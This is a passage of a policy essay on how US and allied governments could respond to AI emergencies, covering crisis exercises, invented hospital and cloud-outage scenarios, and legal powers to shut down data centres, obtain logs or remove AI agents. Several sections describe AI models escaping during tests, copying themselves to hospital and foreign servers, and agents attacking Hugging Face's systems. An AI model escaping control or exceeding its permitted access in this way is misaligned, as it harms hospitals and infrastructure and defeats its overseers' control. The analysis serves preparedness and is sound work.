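Local operators need warnings they can use. According to Senator Elissa Slotkin, CISA identified a threat to water systems in July 2026 and briefed states, including Michigan. MeriTalk reports that she told LoSapio's confirmation hearing the administration was proposing to cut the programmes that provide such warnings. A warning based on secret intelligence is harder to pass on, because many utility managers have no security clearance. CISA can still tell them what to disconnect, but a manager may reasonably hesitate to cut off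 a town's water without seeing the evidence.

Washington is also asking states to do more for themselves. FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state officials to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help, according to *'Batshit Insane'*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams that draws on Politico's reporting. A state with good reserves would recover faster if it didn't have to wait for federal approval. But a recent FEMA report found that state disaster agencies were typically short of staff and money. An AI failure could also affect all 50 states at once, so they might be unable to help each other as they do after a hurricane, which hits only a few.

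Past exercises suggest that federal and state leaders may fight over who controls the response. In Dark Winter (2001) and Atlantic Storm (2005), which simulated smallpox attacks, these fights slowed the health response while the epidemic doubled and quadrupled, according to History News Network. Hospitals could not cope and vaccine stocks ran out. Dark Winter and the real attacks of 2001 helped persuade the government to build a national supply of smallpox vaccine.

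States and cities have their own ties to other countries. Some Detroit hospitals rely on nurses who live across the river in Windsor, Ontario. If federal officials closed the border during a health emergency without asking Michigan first, they could leave those hospitals short of staff.

### RAND's Viral Uplift exercise

RAND's Viral Uplift exercise is the best available test of an AI crisis in which civilian agencies would handle much of the response. Shenk and colleagues ran it ten times, with groups of about 12 and 119 participants in total, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players had to deal with the pandemic and possible attackers at the same time.

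In Robot Insurgency, players' choices depended largely on who had carried out the attack. Here they depended more on how players understood the threat, including whether AI had only made biological weapons easier to develop or had changed the danger altogether. Leaders who think AI mostly speeds up existing weapons work can rely on strengthening existing measures, such as watching suspicious laboratories, while those who think it makes entirely new weapons possible have more reason to control the AI models.

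Players also weighed whether to restrict AI models or pursue the particular groups that might misuse them. Restrictions would affect many scientists and companies that had done nothing wrong, perhaps including some working on a vaccine. Pursuing particular groups would spare them, but it would work only if intelligence agencies could find those groups in time. Players saw a similar tension between security and scientific or commercial progress. They also considered what another country would have to do before the United States should threaten or retaliate against it.

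The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted ways to monitor the spread of such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Putting early warning first is sensible because it helps no matter who made the virus or what leaders decide about AI models. The scenario may have encouraged that choice, though, since people were already ill. Players responding to the theft of a virus design that nobody had yet built might have put intelligence first.

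RAND describes these needs as capabilities, so matching them to agencies takes some inference. Disease surveillance would start with hospitals, laboratories and state health departments, which send their findings to the CDC. GAO's work on disease surveillance also covers the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Homeland Security's biosurveillance centre and the US Geological Survey, which studies disease in wildlife.

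An earlier White House plan, posted online as *Pandemic Playbook* (2021), offers some independent support for involving this many agencies. Its list of agencies that should attend planning meetings begins with the CDC, the National Institutes of Health and HHS's offices for preparedness and global affairs, then adds the Department of Labor, which sets workplace safety rules. Nurses and ambulance crews would need the department's advice on protective equipment if an AI-designed virus were spreading, but a security official might not think to invite it to the meeting.

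Private companies would matter too. Making a virus from a computer design usually requires DNA, which laboratories can order from specialist firms. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says American screening rules for such orders do not cover the whole private market. It also considers American outbreak detection too reactive. RAND published nine strategies against AI-enabled biological weapons in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND considers the risk manageable only if government, scientists, public health bodies and technology companies develop suitable safeguards.

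### The health department's first 72 hours: a constructed example

The following crisis is invented, but its outbreak borrows from Clade X, a day-long exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran in 2018. In that exercise, a deadly new illness appeared in Germany and Venezuela, and the first patients included American service members at a hospital in Landstuhl, Germany (Global Health NOW, *Clade X*, 2018).

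At 5 am on a Monday, 140 hospitals in eleven American states lose an AI system that checks laboratory results and orders medicines. Staff switch to paper and divert some ambulances to other hospitals. State health departments call HHS, whose preparedness office starts a list of the affected hospitals and what each needs. By noon, CISA still can't tell HHS whether an attack or a fault caused the outage.

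That afternoon, the hospital in Landstuhl reports nine patients with fever and confusion, and German officials describe similar cases in two cities. The CDC wants to know whether anyone in the United States has the same illness. It would normally look for unusual patterns in the electronic records that emergency departments send, but the computer failure has stopped the 140 hospitals from sending them. CDC staff have to telephone the states, which telephone the hospitals, so any domestic cases are much harder to detect.

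On Tuesday morning Germany asks for antiviral drugs from the American stockpile. Ontario, where several hospitals use the same AI system, asks for sedatives and intravenous fluids. American hospitals want all of these, and some order twice what they need because they can't check their own stocks. The State Department wants to give both allies an answer that day, while two governors want a promise that no medicine will leave the country. HHS sends Germany a small shipment of antivirals and asks American hospitals to count their supplies by hand before it decides on the rest.

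The Principals Committee meets at 5 pm, 36 hours after the first failure. An intelligence official suggests that somebody may have released a virus in both countries and disabled American hospitals just as people began to fall ill, so that doctors would miss the outbreak. The health secretary, who is there by invitation, can test this theory because other hospitals in the same American cities don't use the AI system and still have working records. If the virus were spreading there, some patients would probably have gone to those hospitals, but the CDC has found none. The theory remains possible because more people could still fall ill, but the committee has a good reason to wait before accusing anyone.

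By 5 am on Thursday, the developer has traced the failure to its own update, and most of the hospitals are working normally. The German outbreak is still growing, and nobody has found a connection between the two events. HHS has still had to handle them together for three days because both needed the same staff and medicines.

### Whether to invite so many agencies

Inviting more agencies can slow the discussion. Each secretary brings a department's interests and advisers to the meeting, and a dozen opening statements can use up the first hour. Secrets are also harder to keep when more people know them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and a small group of advisers deliberated for almost a week before the public learned of the Soviet missiles, which gave them time to move away from an immediate air strike. A wider group might not have kept the secret for so long.

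Fear of another attack could also make leaders impatient with a long meeting. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive steps, even disruptive ones.

Kennedy's advisers could work in a small group in 1962 because the most important evidence came from American spy planes. In an AI crisis, much of it would come from hospitals, banks and power companies, and a meeting that left out the agencies in contact with them might quickly reach a decision based on the wrong facts. Even in the much calmer situation of the Medicare breach, Australia's AI Safety Institute was unaware of the breach for the first days because nobody had thought to call. Secrecy would also achieve less than it did in 1962, since patients and bank customers would already know that something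 was wrong.

The committee can limit discussion of secret military plans to a small group and bring in civilian agencies for the questions they can answer. In the constructed example, the health secretary needed to hear the intelligence official's theory to challenge it, but didn't need to know where American submarines were. Even with only ten leaders, Clade X included both a health secretary and a director of the CDC.

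Before a crisis, each civilian agency needs at least two senior people with security clearances and secure telephones, so that one can attend meetings while the other runs the response. The White House also needs their numbers in advance, including those at agencies it rarely calls.

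## Legal powers at home and abroad

Officials responding to an AI crisis need legal authority for whatever they decide to do. American law contains many emergency powers, but Congress wrote most of them to deal with foreign enemies, criminals or storms, and some are about to expire. The powers also differ in how far they extend abroad. An American court can often make an American company act on its computers in Ireland, because the company has to obey American law wherever its machines are. But an FBI agent can't simply go into those computers, because Irish law governs what foreign police may do in Ireland.

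| Action | Who can order it in the United States | What changes abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down a data centre or cloud service | A judge, for servers used in a crime; the president, for some communications facilities | American companies may still have to obey; other owners answer to their own governments |
| Obtain a developer's logs | Prosecutors and courts; the president, under the Defense Production Act | Courts can demand data that an American company controls abroad |
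| Stop a developer from running a model | Nobody, under any law clearly written for the purpose | Export controls can block foreign access |
| Remove an AI agent from private computers | The owner, or a judge | The host country must normally agree |
| Monitor networks | The owner; a judge, for police and some intelligence work | Intelligence agencies face fewer limits when they watch foreigners |
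| Use the armed forces | The president, within narrow limits on law enforcement | The president, subject to Congress and international law |
| Disable systems | See the first and fourth rows | The president, acting through the military or the CIA |

### Shutting down a data centre

The quickest way to shut down part of a data centre is to ask its owner. A cloud company can usually suspend a dangerous customer within minutes under its own contract. Legal powers matter when the company refuses, or when it wants an official order to protect it from claims by customers who lose service.

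If someone has used the servers to commit a crime, the FBI can ask a judge for a search warrant to seize them. This is routine police work, but it works better for a few racks of machines than for a cloud service spread over several states.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close radio stations or take them over after proclaiming a national emergency. To close a facility for "wire communication", the president must proclaim a war or the threat of one. "Wire communication" facilities probably include the cables that connect a data centre to the internet. No president has used section 706 against the internet, so it is untested whether the term also covers the computers inside the data centre.

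The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president freeze property and block transactions after declaring a national emergency. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. The law would apply much more easily to a Chinese-owned data centre in Virginia than to one owned by Amazon. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs, which suggests that judges may resist other new uses of it.

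A US president can't simply seize a data centre. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition some property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

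### Getting the logs

Prosecutors investigating a crime can demand a company's internal records with a grand jury subpoena. They generally need a warrant to read a customer's stored messages, though a provider may hand them over voluntarily if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The CLOUD Act of 2018 clarified that American providers must produce data they control even if they store it abroad. A company can therefore face conflicting laws when the country where the data is stored forbids the transfer. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that reduce these conflicts.

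The U.S. government can also demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act. President Biden used the act in a 2023 order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). President Trump repealed that order when he returned to office, but the power remained. It would be useful in a crisis because the government doesn't need evidence of a crime to use it.

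### Stopping a model

Title I, the best-known part of the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue and control how scarce materials are distributed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a priority order must be "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the market.

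In an AI crisis, the act could put a damaged power company first in line for replacement equipment, or secure computing power for defenders. Using the act to switch off a model would be harder, because Congress designed it to get things made and delivered. A president might argue that giving a developer's computers other work amounts to the same thing, but a court could easily disagree.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) if Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the act had never been used to make a company supply a product it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. Anthropic refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*. The dispute left open whether the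 act can be used in these ways. It was also about making a company provide more than it wanted to, whereas in a crisis the government might want the company to stop.

Officials may not need a formal power to stop a model. Leicht writes in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, that the US administration asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, and that OpenAI agreed although no law required it. Leicht also says that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which took the model off the market altogether. Export rules can cover technology shared with foreign nationals inside the United States as well as technology sent abroad, so a company that can't tell which of its users are foreign nationals may have to cut everyone off.

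Informal requests work well when the company is cooperative and worried about what the government might do next. They also leave no order for a court to review. A developer that believed its model was safe, or that stood to lose billions of dollars, might refuse when its cooperation was most needed.

### Powers that expire in December

Congress keeps renewing the DPA for short periods. A stopgap funding law moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to a draft of the law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a law protecting companies when they share information about cyber threats now expires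 on the same day as the DPA. Government funding also runs out that day, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a partial shutdown as possible.

The DPA also lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts that take priority over other customers' orders, though they can arguably still place priority orders under existing contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a few parts of the act survive. One lets competing companies cooperate under government-approved agreements without breaking antitrust law.

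That surviving part could be especially useful in an AI crisis, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could agree in advance to search their logs for the same agent and share what they find. They would have to start early. Trump used this part of the act in June 2026 to let munitions makers work together, and that arrangement had taken nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

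### Removing an agent from private computers

The FBI has already removed malicious code from private computers without first asking their owners. In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into email servers around the world and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners deleted the shells, but hundreds of American servers still had them in April, when a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove them.

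FBI agents connected to each shell, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. They tried to notify the owners afterwards, but they did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software. These limits made the operation easier to justify, but meant that a server could still be vulnerable.

A 2016 change to Rule 41, which governs federal search warrants, makes such operations practical. Before then, judges could authorise most searches only within their own districts. Now a single warrant can cover hacked computers across the country if the damage has reached at least five districts. It can also cover computers whose location is hidden by technical means. The FBI must still show probable cause that a crime has occurred. The rule mentions searching, seizing and copying data but not deleting it, so the legal basis for these operations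 is less secure than their success suggests.

An AI agent would be harder to remove than a web shell. The shells stayed where they were, and the FBI knew which command would delete them. An agent might move to another machine while a judge was reviewing the warrant application, or run inside a program that a hospital needed. The FBI would have to tell the judge what it intended to access or change, and show that deleting the agent would not do more harm than leaving it in place.

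The cleanup of the PlugX spyware depended on each country's own law. Hackers working for China had used one version of PlugX to infect computers in many countries. French police and the French security firm Sekoia found a way to make it delete itself. By January 2025 the FBI had used their method, under American warrants, to clean about 4,200 computers in the United States. Sekoia offered to help other governments do the same, but each had to decide whether its own law allowed it.

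A warrant from a judge in Pennsylvania can excuse the FBI from American laws against breaking into computers, but not from German ones. If the FBI deleted the AI agent from a server in Germany, Germany might also regard that as foreign police work, which international law generally forbids without the host country's consent. The server's owner can delete the AI agent or hire an American company to do it, but the owner's permission doesn't necessarily let the FBI act in Germany.

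The line between domestic and foreign powers is less clear in practice, because investigators don't always know where a computer is. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant to hack visitors to a child abuse website, and the operation reached more than 8,000 computers in about 120 countries. Foreign governments may tolerate this when the target is a child abuser, but they would probably object more if American code deleted files on a hospital server.

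Formal requests for help under treaties often take months. More than 70 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent requests. Those contacts can ask a foreign provider to preserve data. They can't authorise another country's police to delete an AI agent, so a government that wants to quickly delete one hosted abroad needs an agreement with the host country beforehand.

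### Monitoring networks

Network owners can generally monitor their networks for attacks and tell the government what they find. The information-sharing law that expires in December makes this safer for companies. It suits an AI crisis well because it defines a cyber threat by what happens to a computer, not by who is responsible. Police can also watch an intruder on a network if the owner permits it. But the wiretap law that allows this describes the intruder as "a person", and no court seems to have decided whether an AI agent qualifies.

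Agencies that gather foreign intelligence work under different rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let them collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American internet and telephone companies without a court order for each target. More than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected this way, according to government figures reported by Michigan Public (2026).

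Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Surveillance continues because the law lets existing court authorisations remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Those authorisations last until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he worried that internet companies might stop complying. The government can still ask the surveillance court to compel them.

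If Congress does not renew the law by March, the government will generally need an individual court order for surveillance that section 702 used to cover, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That is feasible for a known Chinese hacking unit but much harder for an uncontrolled AI on a rented foreign server, because the AI has no government behind it and its developer may be an American company with its own privacy rights. Intelligence agencies can still collect much of the communication between foreigners outside the United States under a 1981 presidential order, which does not expire.

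### Troops and disaster relief

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from enforcing the law inside the United States unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Military engineers can still help restore electricity or repair a hospital's network, because that isn't law enforcement. A governor can also use the state's National Guard, which the act doesn't cover while it is under state control.

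The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets the president send troops to help a state suppress an insurrection, or to enforce federal law when rebellion or unlawful resistance prevents the courts from doing so. The president must first order the insurgents to go home. An AI crisis could lead to riots or looting that met the act's conditions, but the act was not written to deal with software.

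The Stafford Act of 1988 governs most federal disaster relief. A governor normally has to ask for help, although the president can act alone when the federal government has the main responsibility. In March 2020 Trump used that exception to declare a nationwide emergency over Covid-19. The act lets the government provide money, supplies and people, but doesn't give it the power to shut anything down.

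The Stafford Act distinguishes a "major disaster" from an "emergency". A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An AI failure that left hospitals without working computers might not qualify. It could still be an emergency, since the president has wide discretion to decide when states need help. Emergency aid is more limited, however, and the president must report to Congress if it exceeds $5 million. The act applies only in American states and territories, so aid to Canada or Germany would need different legal authority.

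### Disabling systems in another country

American law gives the military more freedom abroad than at home. Congress has confirmed that the secretary of defence can, when properly authorised, conduct secret cyber operations to defend the United States and its allies. In 2018 it also approved in advance a response to sustained cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The Pentagon must tell the relevant congressional committees about sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. The CIA can also act covertly, but the president has to approve each operation in writing.

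The advance approval would not cover an uncontrolled AI, even one running in China, unless the Chinese government was behind the attack. The president could probably rely instead on the constitutional power to defend the country. If a bombing raid or other use of force brought American troops into hostilities, the War Powers Resolution would require the president to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end their involvement after about 60 days unless Congress approved it.

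The United Nations Charter forbids force against another state unless the Security Council approves it or a country is defending itself against an armed attack. If an American-made AI copied itself to a data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia would not have committed an armed attack. The United States holds that it may still use force in self-defence if the host country is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat, but many governments reject that view.

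States also disagree about operations that delete or disable software without physical damage. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no general rule against entering another country's computers, as long as the operation did not coerce that country's government or use force. France said in 2019 that a foreign state's cyberattack on French systems could violate French sovereignty. If the United States disabled an AI agent running in Paris, Britain might therefore see the operation as self-help and France might see it as a breach of international law.

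Getting the other country's consent avoids most of these difficulties. American military cyber teams have often worked on other countries' networks by invitation, including in Ukraine before Russia's 2022 invasion. A rival is less likely to invite them, and may not believe they would delete only the agent.

### When the cause is a domestic company's own system

Suppose an American company's model escapes during a test, then copies itself to computers in Ohio hospitals and to a rented server in Frankfurt. Nobody stole it, and nobody told it to leave. Many of the strongest federal powers would fit this case badly:

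- IEEPA requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad.
- Section 706 requires war, or the threat of it, before the president can close wire facilities.
- Surveillance orders for individual intelligence targets require a foreign power or its agent.
- FBI warrants require evidence of a crime, and American hacking offences generally require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally.

Once the US president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. The law covers solar storms, physical attacks and "a malicious act using electronic communication". An AI agent that disrupted a power grid while looking for a shortcut in a test might have no malicious intent, so this law might not cover the disruption either. The energy secretary would probably act anyway, but a company that lost money by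 obeying the order, or was sued for refusing, would have reason to challenge it.

This difficulty could get worse as investigators learn more. When Hugging Face first reported the July attack, the FBI could reasonably have suspected a human hacker, which would probably have been enough for a warrant. Once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, a judge might have asked who had committed the crime. Prosecutors could have replied that someone at the company had been reckless, or had learned what the agents were doing and let them continue, but either claim would have taken longer to prove.

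The gap matters less if everyone cooperates. In July, OpenAI could stop its own agents and Hugging Face could clean its own servers, so neither needed a federal order. In the Ohio example, the hospitals could delete their copies, the company could stop its own, and the president could offer aid under the Stafford Act. The gap becomes a real problem if the developer has lost control of the copies and thousands of computer owners don't know they have one. The government may then want to enter private machines quickly, but its best legal tool for doing so was made for catching hackers.

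*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through scenarios involving an AI that escapes, stolen model weights and biological weapons. It calls for clearer responsibilities among federal agencies, plans for particular emergencies, and "triggers" for putting those plans into effect. If a trigger were based on what an AI was doing, officials could respond without first establishing whom it was acting for.

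### The dispute over new emergency powers

Supporters of new powers can argue that a president will act in a serious AI emergency whether or not a suitable law exists. Without one, government lawyers will stretch an existing law to fit, and companies will lose time disputing whether they must obey. A law written beforehand could specify what officials may order and when they must stop. Laws written during a panic tend to be worse. Leicht, who is wary of government control over AI, makes this point about the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

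Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, regardless of who caused it. Such damage includes disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, or to health services or communications. The regulations would not let British officials shut down a server in another country, such as one in Dublin. They end within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can also review them. British governments have never used these powers, even during Covid-19, so nobody knows how well the safeguards would work in a real emergency.

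Opponents can point to many emergency powers that outgrew their purpose. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic suggests how a power meant for emergencies could become a bargaining tool in a contract dispute. National emergencies also tend to last. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

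The government's record on surveillance gives opponents another reason for caution. According to media reports cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, the intelligence court criticised the government for using filters to find Americans' messages without recording the searches as required. The ruling remains secret. The FBI says that more than 99 per cent of its searches comply with the rules, but if the government hasn't counted some searches, that figure can't show how many broke them. A power to search private computers for AI agents would raise a similar risk, because officials might also find a lot of unrelated material.

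Leicht worries that control over AI will build up in the executive branch through a series of reasonable-looking steps, with each new danger justifying another restriction and much of the evidence kept secret. He wants Congress to pass a basic law soon, and he wants civilian agencies to stay involved so that intelligence agencies don't make all the decisions. He also wants independent evaluators to test models, protection for whistleblowers, and an investigator that could demand evidence about incidents but couldn't regulate companies. These measures would help more with slow decisions, such as whether to release a model, than with restraining an order that takes effect within an hour.

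Time limits, courts and notice to Congress are better suited to that kind of order. A House bill to renew the DPA until 2031 would let the president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also cap control over the civilian distribution of a material at one year, with a possible 180-day extension if the president reports to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The emergency requirement is weaker than it looks, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own, and Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end one over a president's objection. Members of both parties have proposed ending such emergencies after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue them.

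A year would be far too long for an order to stop a single AI model. A narrower law could let one named official order a developer or cloud company to isolate a system for 72 hours, with a judge's approval required for any extension. Congress could receive notice within 48 hours, as it does for sensitive military cyber operations, and the company could claim compensation if the order proved unjustified. The law could also let a judge authorize officials to remove an uncontrolled AI agent from private computers without proof of a crime, provided that they touched nothing else and told the owners.

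Even this could be abused, since an official could use the 72 hours to punish a company just before an important product launch. But the official would have to sign the order and defend it in court three days later, whereas informal pressure by telephone gives the company no order to challenge. Time limits should be short enough to prevent abuse without letting the power lapse during a crisis. The DPA's repeated expiry dates are a poor model because, if an AI agent began spreading on 12 December and Congress had missed its deadline, the government could lose the power to demand logs under the act.

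## How action at home and action abroad interfere

A lawful and sensible order can help at home and still do damage abroad, or the reverse. If the Pentagon raises the readiness of its forces because power stations are failing in Texas, officials in Beijing may think it is preparing to attack. If the White House shuts down a computer service to protect American hospitals, it may cut off a British tax office as well. Work at home and abroad may also require the same specialists, and a warning that hospitals need may contain information the government wants to hide from other countries.

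### Measures that a rival may misread

Governments have the most reason to expect an attack on their networks when they are about to attack another country, so defensive measures at home can look like preparation for an attack abroad. If the United States disconnected its power companies from the internet and recalled its cyber specialists from leave, a Chinese analyst would see much the same activity whether the United States feared an uncontrolled AI agent or Chinese retaliation. If it also put bombers on alert, the analyst would find it harder to believe that an AI agent was the reason.

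On 11 September 2001, the Pentagon put American forces on their highest alert since 1973 while Russia was holding a military exercise. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, later recalled telling President Putin about the alert by telephone. He said he already knew and had called off the exercise. That conversation was easy partly because the attacks were on television and nobody suspected Russia. In an AI crisis, the president might have to reassure whichever government the intelligence agencies suspected most.

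Officials can reduce this risk by starting with measures that would be of little use in an attack. China would learn almost nothing about American plans for Taiwan from seeing engineers sent to power stations, but it might learn something from seeing bombers moved to Guam. However, leaders may also want, as players in the Robot Insurgency exercise did, to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, and deterrence works only if those countries notice it.

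### Services that allies share

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a company runs as one system and rents out to customers. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' (AWS) region in northern Virginia disrupted Britain's tax office and Lloyds Banking Group, according to Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government why. AWS had run a separate British region since 2016, but Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester, said that at least part of each organisation's systems must have depended on Virginia, perhaps through software bought from another company.

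AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several such hidden links. Some customers couldn't sign in to regions outside Virginia, and a defect made one database product rely on a Virginia service wherever in the world it ran. An American official who ordered a shutdown might therefore have no list of the foreign services that would fail, and the allies might not have one either.

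Many organisations guard against failures by spreading their work across several data centres in the same region, but this doesn't help if the whole region goes offline. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centres in the Emirates, which standard backup plans did not allow for. Residents could not pay for taxis or check their bank balances, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. An order to disconnect a region would defeat the same backup plans.

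Companies already cause smaller problems of this sort when they protect themselves. In October 2026 the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize found malicious activity in its systems and took some of them offline. Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026* (2026) reports that the incident affected online services and supplies in the United States and the Benelux, though the shops stayed open.

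### Too few people for both fronts

A military cyber team that can find an AI agent in a Texas power company's network could do the same for Taiwan, but it couldn't do both on the same night. The few people who can analyse an unfamiliar AI model would be in even greater demand. Hospitals that had lost the internet could use commercial communications satellites, but the navy might want the same capacity for its ships in the Pacific. Cabinet members' time is also limited, and a secretary of state who spends the morning on hospital computers has less time to call the Japanese government.

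An attacker could create this shortage on purpose. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise in which the American side tried to defend a wide range of systems against an AI attacker. The attacker turned to undefended logistics software and corrupted the data used to schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that Beijing could use such methods to slow an American mobilisation over Taiwan. According to The Sociable, attacks on American substations and water plants in RAND's 2024 exercise Inverted Rook were similarly meant to interrupt US involvement in a conflict overseas. These scenarios show how an attack might work and are not evidence that anyone is planning one.

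Even when there are enough people, they may not work together. An observer quoted by FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, said ministries at a NATO exercise tended to "work beside each other but not with each other". Some players joined from their home countries, and the teams struggled to coordinate across time zones. More practice would help with coordination. To deal with a shortage of specialists, governments need to decide beforehand which teams will stay at home whatever happens abroad. That decision will be hard to keep to, because some of those teams may have little to do while an ally is asking for help.

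### Warnings that contain secrets

A government may keep a software flaw secret so it can use the flaw for spying. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used one in Windows for years. It told Microsoft only after someone stole the tool that exploited it, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, malware that the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. The NSA's secrecy was only part of the problem, because the trusts could have installed the patch by then, but an earlier warning would have given them years rather than weeks to install it.

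Suppose an informant in a foreign laboratory reports that escaped AI agents are looking for a flaw in a common hospital pump. If Washington warns all 6,000 or so American hospitals, the foreign government may learn both that the pumps are vulnerable and that someone in the laboratory is informing. Intelligence agencies can partly solve this by writing the report in two parts, with the source in the secret part and a short instruction, such as "disconnect this model of pump tonight", in the part that anyone may read. A rival could still work out the flaw from the instruction, but by then the pumps should be offline.

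Officials in three European exercises reached a similar view. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks. Players found specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence. They were less sure about sharing intelligence abroad, and debated whether to share it with a few trusted countries or with many, including potential adversaries. A small group protects sources better, but if AI agents are using a rival's computers, the rival's engineers may need the warning most.

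CISA, the American cyberdefence agency, has also run two exercises on this problem with companies and foreign partners to inform a playbook for AI security incidents, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation

All the players in the Robot Insurgency exercise were on the American side, so none of them had to interpret American actions from abroad. A simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, however, included players representing China. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held it alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies.

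In the exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants first heard about the institute's research on AI misuse, system failures and cybersecurity. They then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. As the scenario developed, they saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and learned that China might have achieved AGI. Some players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, how to contain the danger and what response would be proportionate, while their departments had different priorities.

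The institute concluded that current ways of handling crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. That was his impression, but governments do have plans for cyberattacks and disasters that would cover parts of the scenario.

The institute's account, a short blog post, omits how many people took part, how long they played, what each team decided and how the scenario ended. The most useful missing detail is how the Chinese team interpreted what the Americans did. If it mistook containment for preparation to attack, that would be some evidence that misread signals are a danger. The institute planned to use what it learned in further research on loss of control.

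### Shutting down a cloud region: a constructed example

This crisis is hypothetical, though several technical details come from real outages. AI agents have been disrupting American power companies for two days. Officials have traced them to a large cloud region in Virginia but can't tell the machines running the agents from those of other customers. The cloud company agrees to disconnect the whole region, which avoids a dispute over legal powers. The Pentagon can't rule out a Chinese attack and has already put Guam-based bombers on alert.

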